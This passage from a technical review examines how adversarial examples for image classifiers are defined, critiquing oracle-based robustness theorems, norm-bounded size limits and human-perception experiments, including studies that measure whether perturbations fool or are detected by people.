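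Wang and colleagues derive two corollaries for distances that are norms on the feature spaces. Under Corollary 5.1, a model that extracts all the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is. The two-value example in the previous section, where the oracle ignores x2, is a case of this kind. Under Corollary 5.2, a model that extracts exactly the oracle's features is strong-robust, even if the two distances are different norms. Wang and colleagues summarise this as "norm doesn't matter". They combine the results into four cases:

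| Case | Uses features the oracle does not | Misses features the oracle uses | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| II | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| III | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IV | No | Yes | Yes | No |

They use Case II to explain why accurate models are so easy to fool. One of their examples is a spam filter that counts words. A spammer can change the filter's answer without changing the visible message by adding words in a font too small for a reader to see. They also use Case II to explain why one adversarial image often fools several networks. If different networks learn similar unnecessary features, a change to those features affects all of them.

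### A fixed distance forces a gap between classes

Continuity almost everywhere does not guarantee a fixed distance δ_f for the target model, just as it did not for the oracle. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, almost every input has some distance within which its label stays the same, but that distance can shrink as inputs approach a boundary.

If inputs are single numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a model answers A above 0.5 and B below, then two random inputs less than δ apart have different labels with probability δ/(2 − δ), for any δ up to 0.5. This probability is about 5% at δ = 0.1, and it is never zero. It would be zero only if the inputs avoided a strip of width δ around the boundary. In general, the fixed-distance condition requires any two inputs with different labels to be at least δ_f apart in the model's feature space, leaving aside inputs that occur with probability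 zero.

If the inputs fill the whole feature space, there are no gaps between them, so one can get from any point to any other in steps shorter than δ_f. The label stays the same at each step, so the model must give every input the same label. The corollaries take the feature spaces to be all of ℝⁿ, the set of all lists of n real numbers, so if inputs can fall anywhere in that space, only a constant model satisfies the condition.

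Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a related result about any classifier on the set of all n-by-n images, so it applies to the oracle too. In every class but one, a small perturbation can change the label of all but a tiny fraction of the images. Measured by the number of changed pixels, the size of this perturbation grows no faster than n, while the image has n² pixels. Nearly all possible images look like static, so natural photographs of different objects could still be far apart, but an attacker's images do not have to be natural photographs.

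Dropping the fixed distance avoids the gap but leaves a very weak condition. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (2018) assumes only that almost every input has some neighbourhood in which the label is constant. Ordinary classifiers, including ones that are easy to fool, meet this condition because the neighbourhood can be as small as necessary.

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, face the same difficulty in a logic for describing robust classifiers. They call a label robust at an input if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of any size. They note that too many models count as robust with ordinary Euclidean neighbourhoods, so they propose that a person choose the neighbourhoods. The person marks some training images as clear examples of their class, and only what follows from those marks counts as robust. In their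 example, a person marks three of five images of an 8 as clear and none of three images of a 7, so the label 8 is robust for the three marked images and the label 7 is robust for none. This reintroduces human judgement without using a distance between images, but it does not measure how large a change an image can withstand, which they leave for future work.

### What "finer topology" means

Wang and colleagues call the implication in Theorem 4.4 a "finer topology", but this is not what the term normally means. The topology of a distance is its collection of open sets. A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that stays inside the set. The model's topology is finer than the oracle's if every set that is open under d_g is also open under d_f. In terms of distances, for every input x and every radius r there must be a radius s such that

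d_f(x, x′) < s implies d_g(x, x′) < r

This implication is the converse of the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues give the standard definition in their appendix, so the mismatch is a mistake, not a different convention.

If a model extracts x1 and x2 and the oracle extracts only x1, the model's topology is finer in the standard sense, so the theorem as worded would make the model strong-robust. But x2 can change by any amount while d_g stays at zero, so the theorem's inequality fails. Corollary 5.1 agrees with the inequality, so the theorem makes sense only if "finer" and "coarser" are swapped.

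The standard definition of topological equivalence also covers every radius, while the theorem fixes one pair of thresholds, δ_f and δ_g. Suppose d_f is always 1,000 times d_g. The two distances then have the same open sets. But if δ_f and δ_g are both 0.1, two inputs with d_g = 0.01 have d_f = 10, and the implication fails. With δ_f still at 0.1, it holds only if δ_g is at most 0.0001. So two distances can be topologically equivalent even though the model reacts strongly to changes that are tiny for the oracle.

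### When an extra feature does harm

Corollary 5.1 depends on the "only if" half of Theorem 4.4, and the proof of that half contains an error. The faulty step goes from the continuity assumption to the claim that two inputs more than δ_f apart have different labels. Continuity implies only that nearby inputs share a label, and distant inputs can share one too. For example, two photographs of cats may have very different features.

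The constant model that Wang and colleagues call strong-robust is a counterexample to the corollary. Unnecessary features can harm robustness only if the decision rule uses them. The constant model's rule ignores them, so it gives every input the same label however many it extracts.

The harm an unnecessary feature does depends on its weight and range. Suppose the oracle's margin is x1, with x1 spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model's margin is x1 + 0.01 × x2, with x2 between 0 and 1. Changing x2 can alter the model's label only if x1 lies between −0.01 and 0, which is true of 0.5% of inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that a continuous model is either strong-robust or, for almost all inputs, not robust at all, but this model is neither. Corollary 5.1 is more plausible when a model uses many unnecessary features or gives a few of them large weights.

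*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) later describes similar features without reference to an oracle. It calls a feature useful if it is correlated with a class, and nonrobust if a small adversarial perturbation makes it correlate with another class instead. A model that relies on such features resembles case II, since it can be accurate and still easy to fool. But an unnecessary feature is not always nonrobust. For example, a large watermark is unnecessary because people ignore it when they name the object in a photograph, but a small perturbation may not be able to remove it.

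Wang and colleagues recommend removing unnecessary features, and a related method from the same group deletes the ones that change most under attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, seems to have a similar effect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop nonrobust features. It suggests this happens because every feature an attack flips adds to the training error, so a model does better without features that flip easily.

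### Shared features and different norms

In Corollary 5.2, the model and the oracle extract the same features, but their decision rules can still differ. Wang and colleagues describe a space of ten inputs in which a model with the oracle's features draws its boundary in the wrong place. They calculate that the model gives the two inputs different labels in 60% of the pairs that the oracle finds similar and labels alike. They regard this as rare for a well-trained model and exclude it through the continuity assumption. But a misplaced boundary causes the same problem in an infinite space if inputs occur near it.

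*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes between adversarial examples that exploit a neural network's nonrobust features and those that do not use them directly, which it calls "adversarial bugs". Removing the unnecessary features would not necessarily eliminate these bugs.

The claim that the norm does not matter rests on a standard theorem that all norms on ℝⁿ have the same open sets. As with the distances that differ by a factor of 1,000, this does not make them interchangeable at a fixed size. For a perturbation η of n values,

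‖η‖_∞ ≤ ‖η‖_2 ≤ √n × ‖η‖_∞

The left-hand inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right-hand inequality does when all values change by the same amount. √n is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 model keeps its label under every perturbation with an L2 norm up to 0.5, the limit RobustBench uses. In the L-infinity norm, this guarantees the same label only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of RobustBench's L-infinity limit of 8/255. The equivalence of norms guarantees this model some safe L-infinity limit, but that limit can be far smaller than the changes a person would overlook.

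A norm also probably cannot describe how similar two images look to a person. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) notes that whether a person detects a perturbation depends on the image it is added to. For example, faint grain is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel, but a norm gives it the same size on both. The paper still treats robustness under a norm as a reasonable lower bound on robustness under human perceptual distance, because people often cannot see perturbations with a small norm.

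This objection applies to norms on pixel values. A norm on the oracle's features can avoid it, because the same grain can change the extracted features a lot in one image and only a little in another. Wang and colleagues note that most earlier studies equate the oracle's distance with a pixel norm, and they do the same in their own experiments.

### The network experiments

Wang and colleagues tested five trained networks with random and adversarial perturbations. They made the random ones by changing every pixel value by the same amount, up or down with equal probability, and the adversarial ones with the fast gradient sign method. They measured perturbation size in the L-infinity norm, in steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They tested the ImageNet residual network on 50,000 validation images.

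| Network | Unaltered | Random, 10 steps | Adversarial, 1 step | Adversarial, 5 steps | Adversarial, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, ImageNet | 94.11% | 92.88% | 58.33% | 39.43% | 38.53% |
| OverFeat, ImageNet | 79.44% | 77.62% | 59.22% | 42.70% | 34.85% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.31% | 94.30% | 92.94% | 68.15% | 29.61% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.30% | 95.30% | 85.27% | 47.18% | 25.29% |
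| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 93.95% | 93.77% | 78.07% | 37.67% | 20.92% |

Random perturbations hardly affect accuracy, while adversarial ones of the same size reduce it sharply. To explain this, Wang and colleagues consider the set of images that a network's features place close to a given image. They argue that this set is a very thin ellipsoid in pixel space, so a random change mostly runs along it, while an adversarial change crosses it in the thin direction. They assume that the corresponding set for a human observer has no very thin direction, but they did not test this with people.

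The contrast between random and adversarial changes doesn't by itself support the theory, because it also follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, which involves no oracle. An adversarial change shifts that sum in proportion to the number of values, n. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and if all weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

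The results also show a problem with defining strong-robustness as a probability. Wang and colleagues do not specify how to draw the pairs of inputs. If x′ is a random neighbour of x, the wide residual network could count as strong-robust with a small α, since random changes leave its accuracy at 95.30%. But adversarial changes of the same size reduce its accuracy to 25.29%.

To improve robustness, Wang and colleagues proposed "Siamese training". They feed an image and a randomly perturbed copy through two copies of a network with shared weights, and penalise the distance between the two sets of features. This pushes the network toward satisfying the implication in Theorem 4.4, provided the two images are similar according to the oracle. On CIFAR-10, it raised a VGG network's accuracy under 10-step attacks from 20.92% to 65.98% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. Stability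 training, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two images, achieved only 20.25%.

On MNIST, Siamese training helped the least of the three methods tested. Accuracy under 10-step attacks was 91.53% for the original network, 92.76% with Siamese training, 93.30% with stability training and 95.57% with adversarial training. These figures all come from a single-step attack, so a stronger one might lower them.

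Wang and colleagues also proposed scoring a model by the average oracle distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. They assign a distance of δ_g to inputs that have no adversarial example within δ_g. For images, they replace the oracle's distance with the L-infinity norm. The reported scores equal the sum of the network's accuracies at attack sizes from 0 to 10 steps. For the original VGG network on CIFAR-10, this sum is 4.98 out of a possible 11, and Siamese training raises it to 8.93.

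The calculation assumes that any perturbation at or above the maximum changes the oracle's label. The reported scores imply a maximum of 11 steps, which is far too low for MNIST, because the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered by about 64 steps remained legible.

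## Whether an unchanged label means an unnoticed change

People often notice a change to an image and still give it the same label. Less often, they give a new label to an image that they cannot tell from the original. Balda and colleagues call L_g > 0 the "undetectability constraint", as if an unchanged label meant that nobody had noticed the change.

### Visible changes that keep the label

Adding visible noise to a photograph, like recolouring a wall in a picture or cropping a boxing broadcast, can leave the label unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose perturbations of 32 steps on the 0 to 255 scale so that people would notice the noise on the screen but, with unlimited time, would still name the right object.

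Fazlija and colleagues, who set separate conditions for the label and for visible modification, also state their definition formally. They write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels that human annotators give to an image x, and R_H(x) for a human rating of how modified x looks. The original x must have exactly one correct label, and the target model f must get it right. An altered image x′ is then an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

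- Semantic preservation: the label with the highest P_H is the same for x and x′.
- Attack success: f(x′) differs from the label with the highest P_H for x′.
- Δ-imperceptibility: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, where E is the average and the originals come from a stated source, such as ImageNet.

Semantic preservation and attack success together serve the same purpose as Balda and colleagues' two inequalities. Without the assumptions about x, an attacker could claim success by leaving alone an image that the model already mislabelled, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another on an image that has several. Fazlija and colleagues wrote the definition for attacks without a pixel norm, but none of the three conditions depends on that restriction.

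The rating condition compares altered images with their source rather than with an ideal of realism. ImageNet photographs are often old, badly lit and low in resolution, so an altered image may look just as poor and still pass. Even so, all six attacks in the SCOOTER study failed the condition.

Both human conditions can still miss changes that people notice. If 95% of annotators call the original a cat and 51% call the altered version a cat, the label counts as preserved, although almost half of them now see something else. Averages can also hide a few large failures. If one altered image in 20 scores 3 points higher than its original and the rest score the same, the average rises by 0.15, which is within the tolerance of 0.2.

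### Undetectable changes that cross a boundary

It seems safer to infer an unchanged label from an unnoticed change than the reverse. A person who cannot tell two photographs apart, even with unlimited time to compare them, has no visible reason to call one a cat and the other a dog. This argument holds for most photographs but fails close to the border between two classes.

*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) defines adversarial inputs using images that people cannot tell apart. Two inputs are "indiscriminable" to a person at a given time if the person cannot then acquire or use the knowledge that the inputs are distinct. A Doppelgänger of an input is a different input that is indiscriminable from it, and it is adversarial to a classifier if the classifier gives the two inputs different labels. This definition uses neither a norm nor an oracle.

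Indiscriminability need not be transitive, which means that A can look like B, and B like C, while A and C look different. Kamberov takes an example from Weber's law, a finding in psychology that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity they are judging. Suppose that proportion is 10%, and three grey patches have brightnesses of 100, 108 and 116. Each patch is less than 10% brighter than the one before it, so people can't tell neighbours apart. But the brightest is 16% brighter than the darkest, a difference they can notice.

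If a chain like this leads from a patch that a person calls "dark" to one they call "light", the label has to change between two patches that look the same. Kamberov proves that if chains link all the inputs, every classifier that uses at least two labels gives different labels to some inputs that look the same. This holds whether the classifier is a network, a person or an ideal oracle.

If the attacker may use any image, chains of imperceptible changes link all digital images of the same size. Nobody can see a change of one step out of 255 in each pixel value, and at most 255 such changes turn any image into any other. An oracle that labels every image must therefore change its answer at some imperceptible step between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog.

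If the chains instead leave the inputs in separate groups, a classifier can avoid adversarial look-alikes as long as it has no more labels than there are groups. Wang and colleagues' fixed distance required the same kind of gap between classes. Clean photographs of cats and dogs may well have such a gap, but an attacker can make images that fall inside it.

Near a border between labels, a definition based on labels and one based on look-alikes can classify the same change differently. Suppose the oracle and the target model both switch from "dark" to "light" at a brightness of 105. A change from 103 to 107 flips the model's label and is too small to see, so the two patches are adversarial Doppelgängers. But the oracle's label flips as well, so the change violates L_g > 0. Judged by labels, this model has no adversarial examples. That is reasonable for a model that never makes a mistake, but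 a definition meant to find every change that a person would miss should include this one.

Whether two images are indiscriminable also depends on the viewer and the moment. Kamberov counts two images as indiscriminable if they differ only in a region the viewer does not attend to. The same viewer might see the difference immediately after a hint about where to look, so any measurement of detection has to specify the task.

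### How researchers measure detection

The share of altered images that people detect means little without the share of unaltered images that they wrongly flag. Someone who calls every image altered will catch all the altered ones, however poor their eyesight. Psychologists therefore record a hit rate H, the share of altered images that a person flags, and a false-alarm rate F, the share of unaltered images that the person flags. They combine the two into a measure of sensitivity:

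d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. The formula comes from a simple model in which every image gives the viewer an impression of how altered it looks. The impressions vary from image to image, but those from altered images average d′ standard deviations higher. The viewer flags an image when the impression passes a threshold. A cautious viewer sets a high threshold, which lowers both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. If H and F are equal, d′ is zero and the viewer cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones.

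Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, measured both hit and false-alarm rates. They showed participants 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". The table below gives both rates averaged over ten groups of participants, and its last two columns are calculated from these rates.

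| Size limit | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 70% | 1.85 |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 60% | 0.88 |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the images perturbed at the larger limit pass the human check, even though the participants knew to look for perturbations. Much of that 58% reflects the participants' caution. They almost never flagged a clean image, so they must have flagged images only when they were fairly sure. In the bell-curve model, an equally sensitive viewer with no bias towards either answer would flag 82% of the images perturbed at 16/255 and 67% of those at 8/255.

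Halving the limit reduced the hit rate by about a third but d′ by more than half, because participants also flagged more clean images by mistake. The d′ estimate for 16/255 is rough, since small changes in a false-alarm rate near zero have a large effect on d′. With 4% false alarms instead of 2%, d′ would be 1.55.

Participants did better than chance even at 8/255, the limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, so this limit did not make the perturbations undetectable. The study did not test whether the perturbations preserved the label, because participants did not have to name the objects in the pictures.

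The detection rates in a second study by Zhao and colleagues show only which attacks were more visible than others, not how detectable any of them was. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They believed that half the images were clean, but none were. Participants selected 84% of the images from the most visible attack and 30% of those from the least visible. Because everyone had to choose 20 of the 40, the four rates had to average 50%, however visible the perturbations were.

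The proportion of altered images matters too. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which each participant judges 50 images, five versions each of ten photographs. One version is unperturbed, and the others have perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A participant who called every image perturbed would be right 80% of the time without seeing any of the perturbations. Researchers can detect this from the false alarms on the unperturbed images.

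People also seem to detect perturbations much better when they can compare two images. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw images in pairs and said which one was perturbed, or that both were the same. They were right 88.3% of the time at 16/255 and 60.8% at 8/255, and were at chance at 4/255.

The 88.3% and the 42% that Zhao and colleagues report for the same limit may reflect similar eyesight, even though they seem to contradict each other. When exactly one image of a pair is altered, the bell-curve model predicts that people pick the right one with a probability equal to the share of the curve below d′/√2. For sensitivities of 1.85 and 0.88, this gives 90% and 73%. The comparison is loose, because the attacks and photographs differ and the volunteers could give a third answer. But it shows that the 42% detection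 rate depends on the task and the threshold as much as on the perturbations.

### Can an adversarial example fool a person?

Elsayed and colleagues object to any definition that uses human judgement as the standard. They argue that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, and that a mistake is different from a departure from what people say. For example, whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, but people in a hurry are probably bad at finding it. If an adversarial example had to cause a departure from human judgement, nobody could make one for people.

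If the target "model" is a person and the oracle is the same person, f and g are the same function, so the margins L_f and L_g are equal. No perturbation can then make L_f negative and L_g positive. The definition therefore rules out adversarial perturbations for that person, although whether they exist should be a question for experiment.

Elsayed and colleagues make a parallel argument against requiring perturbations to be imperceptible. They say that a perturbation that changes a person's answer has changed what the person perceives, so it cannot have been imperceptible. This argument is weaker, because a person can call one grey patch dark and another light without being able to detect a difference between them. The argument works only if "imperceptible" means having no effect on the viewer at all.

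Elsayed and colleagues use the label people gave the clean image in place of human judgement of the altered image. They assume the perturbation is too small to change the true class, so they count any different label for the altered image as a mistake. In Diochnos and colleagues' terms, this combines a corrupted instance definition with truth proximity.

### The experiment with brief displays

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether people make such mistakes by showing photographs to 38 participants. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to choose the class. At this speed people make errors even on clean images, so a small influence on their answers becomes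 measurable. The short display also gives the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which the networks in the study lack.

Adversarial examples that fool several networks tend to fool others. The researchers could not compute gradients through a human brain, so they relied on this tendency and optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once. They added a layer in front of each network to blur the image away from the centre, as the eye does.

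Each session mixed four kinds of image:

- clean photographs
- photographs with a perturbation of 32 steps towards the other class of the pair
- photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down
- photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40 steps towards one of the two classes

The flipped perturbation is a control for image quality. It adds the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed predictions on fewer than 1.5% of images for two networks that the researchers had held back for testing. The unflipped perturbations, including those on the unrelated photographs, fooled the same networks 57–89% of the time.

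People were less accurate on images with the adversarial perturbation than on clean images or images with a flipped version of the perturbation. Many participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 combinations of participant and pair. Accuracy on adversarial images was lower than on clean images in 69 of these combinations, and lower than on the flipped controls in 61. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversarial perturbation raised the error rate above that of the flipped control by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

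With the unrelated photographs, both available answers were wrong, so a general loss of quality could not favour either one. For all three pairs, participants still chose the perturbation's target class more than half the time. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled people in a hurry without changing the true class, because a person with unlimited time generally still gives the original label. Their direct evidence for this was thin, consisting of the pictures, which readers can inspect, and an email survey of 13 participants about a spider that many had taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

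Unhurried people therefore usually named the right animal, which the conclusion depends on. But the 4.6 percentage point difference is within the interval for the brief displays, so hurry may not explain much of the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that perturbations of this size may partly hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Biased choices without a changed label

To avoid both problems, Veerabadran and colleagues ran further experiments with no time limit and smaller perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants.

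In one experiment, both images showed, say, a cat, but one was perturbed to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. Participants chose the image with the higher score 53 to 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This preference could arise if one perturbation merely sharpened the picture and the other blurred it.

Another experiment compared a perturbation towards a new class with its mirror image, so both versions contained the same noise. The bias was 5 to 7 points. Participants could still have been picking the more distorted image, since a perturbation distorts a picture more when the two line up. A control experiment confirmed this difference in distortion, but the difference did not explain the choices.

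The most informative design used two versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants sometimes judged which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. A general preference for one of the two images would cancel out, because it would help with one question and hurt with the other. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

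Even perturbations of 2 steps had a tiny but reliable effect. In the two-question design, people chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When participants only had to label single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

These results show more clearly than visible noise does that a person's perception can change while their label stays the same. Everyone still sees an omelette, so the oracle's label doesn't change, but the perturbation measurably influences how people see the picture. Balda and colleagues' constraint doesn't capture this influence because it uses only the sign of L_g. A detection test could also fail to reveal it, since people can lean towards the more cat-like omelette without knowing that anyone has altered it.

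A size limit does not determine the strength of the influence either. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations of 16 steps from a convolutional network, which builds up features from small local filters, and a self-attention network, which compares patches across the whole image. When participants chose the image that looked more like the target class, they picked the self-attention network's version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

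*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) gives reason for caution about any agreement between people and networks. For more conspicuous adversarial images, it found that agreement was weak and varied widely between participants and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from people using a superficial feature, such as colour, to guess among the few answers offered. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. The two-question design rules out a fixed preference for one image, but not a guess based on a faint trace of colour or texture that suits the class in question.

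### Who counts as the oracle?

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) answer the objection in *Adversarial Gain* by treating human perception as a proxy for an oracle, or optimal model. Image datasets, for example, take their labels from what people perceive rather than from a verified ground truth. The paper defines a mistake as a departure from the oracle's output. Because a proxy can be wrong, people can make mistakes, and adversarial examples for people are possible. In the notation of the two margins, f is the person under test and g is something more reliable, so the answer works only if researchers can say what g is.

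The oracle's label could be the literal truth about the photograph, such as which animal stood in front of the camera. No perturbation can change that fact, so the constraint L_g > 0 would exclude nothing. It would still hold if an attacker replaced every pixel and turned a photograph of a cat into a perfect picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues note that an altered image is probably no longer a photograph of any real scene, so its real class is hard to determine. With a malicious PDF file, by contrast, one can run the altered file to see whether it is still malicious.

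Henderson and colleagues also propose adversarial gain, a measure that works without an oracle. It is the distance between a system's outputs for the original and altered inputs, divided by the distance between the inputs. A person has a high gain on an image if a slight change causes a large change in the answer. Their example is "the dress", a photograph whose colours people disagree about. It fits the measure badly because the viewers disagree about the same unaltered picture, so the distance between the inputs is zero.

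High gain also does not prove a mistake. The grey patches at 103 and 107 differ only slightly but get different labels, and both labels are correct. Henderson and colleagues accept this limit, so they compare the gain with the gain between pairs of ordinary inputs and treat unusually high values as likely errors.

A more practical choice for g is a careful observer with unlimited time. The experiment with brief displays already uses a hurried viewer as f and an unhurried one as g, so L_f can be negative while L_g is positive. But the same objection still applies to unhurried viewers, who would be judged against themselves. Elsayed and colleagues say that any attempt to fool such viewers would need a better source of truth than human labels.

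If g is the majority label of careful observers, an individual can be wrong. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how often that happens on difficult images. They generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks strongly disagreed. Sixty people, ten per picture, chose between the two networks' labels with no time limit. An individual's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time and differed on roughly one picture in seven. Disagreement would presumably be less common on ordinary photographs.

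These departures are not necessarily due to carelessness. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images at the boundaries between networks' classes and used them to study how perception differs between people. A majority vote on such images produces a single label by discarding real differences in what people see.

Extra viewing time does not always restore the original label. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found perturbations that changed people's answers about equally often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Even 800 milliseconds is short, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research team labelled CIFAR-10 images attacked at the usual limit of 8/255 and were 25% less accurate than on the clean versions.

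Whether such cases count as adversarial examples depends on the choice of oracle. If g is the careful observer's answer to the altered image, a perturbation that changes this answer also changes the correct label, so the image is not an adversarial example for people or for networks. If the clean image's label remains the standard, as Elsayed and colleagues propose, the observer's new answer is a mistake and the attack has fooled a careful person.

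## Small perturbations that change the label people give

A size limit can replace the oracle only if every perturbation within the limit leaves the oracle's label unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits from MNIST within limits that other researchers had used, and people often read the altered image as a different digit. Models built to withstand perturbations of that size mostly kept the original label, which was now wrong.

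### Errors of sensitivity and invariance

The oracle in this paper can decline to name a class. It gives each input either one of the task's labels or a "garbage class", ⊥, for images that people cannot read as any digit. Starting from a clean input x that the model labels correctly, Tramèr and colleagues define two kinds of adversarial example x′ within distance ε of x:

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, f(x′) differs from f(x).
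- In an invariance adversarial example, f(x′) equals f(x), but g(x′) is a different class from g(x) and is not ⊥.

Sensitivity examples, the familiar kind of adversarial example, are sure to be mistakes only if the oracle's label stays the same, so that g(x′) = g(x). The definition assumes this but does not require it. In an invariance example, the model is wrong because its label stays the same when the oracle's label changes. Invariance examples are attacks under Diochnos and colleagues' error region definition, but Balda and colleagues' inequalities exclude them.

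Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, invariance examples would be trivial to find. If a model mistakes some ordinary 3 for an 8, that 3 would count as an altered version of every 8 in the dataset.

Benchmarks compare the model's answer with the clean image's label, so they score the four possible outcomes as follows:

| | Oracle's label stays | Oracle's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label stays | Correct, rightly | Correct, wrongly |
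| Model's label changes | Error, rightly | Error, perhaps wrongly |

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, shows how one classifier can make both kinds of mistake. The classifier must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It measures a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the coordinates, which is enough for almost perfect accuracy on random test points. An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier takes it for an inner point. The attacker can also scale up the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. Testing inner points only for sensitivity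 would reveal no mistakes.

### Why no size limit prevents both

Let ε*(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the label the oracle gives x. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Otherwise, the distance and the oracle are misaligned.

Suppose the norm is misaligned at x. Let x₂ be the nearest input of another class, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an input that shares x's label but lies farther from x. If researchers train a model to keep its label constant only within some distance ε < ε*(x) of x, the training doesn't prevent it from misclassifying x₁, which is a sensitivity error. If ε is at least ε*(x), the model has to give x₂ the same label as x, which is an invariance error.

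In the two-value example, where the oracle's margin is x1, a change of just over 1 in the L-infinity norm can flip the oracle's label of the clean input (1, 0). A model trained to keep its label under changes of up to 0.9 may still misclassify (1, −100), which the oracle labels A. A model that keeps its label under changes of up to 1.2 must label (−0.1, 0) as A, although the oracle labels it B. A model identical to the oracle would make neither mistake, but it would fail the training objective for changes of up to 1.2.

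Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm, spread over the whole picture, is imperceptible. If a model labels the original picture correctly and no perturbation of that size changes its label, it will also label the pineapple picture "goldfinch".

### Finding an aligned distance is as hard as finding the oracle

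An aligned distance would avoid the trade-off, but the paper's Lemma 4 states that constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows how to construct each from the other.

Given an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier can label every image correctly using one correctly labelled example of each class. It gives a new image the label of the closest example, which by the definition of alignment is the right label. For MNIST it would need ten labelled digits. It would also need one unreadable image to return ⊥ where the oracle does, a case the proof leaves out.

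Conversely, a classifier that always agrees with the oracle can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 between two inputs with different labels.

The lemma has limited implications because alignment is a very strong requirement. No norm meets it when two classes share a border, since an input just inside the border is closer to some inputs on the other side than to most of its own class. A safe size limit requires only a lower bound on ε*(x) for the images in a dataset, and the lemma does not show that such a bound is hard to find. For example, a limit of 1/255 is probably safe for nearly all clean photographs, but a model that is robust within that limit may still fail on larger changes that keep the label.

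### How the MNIST images were made

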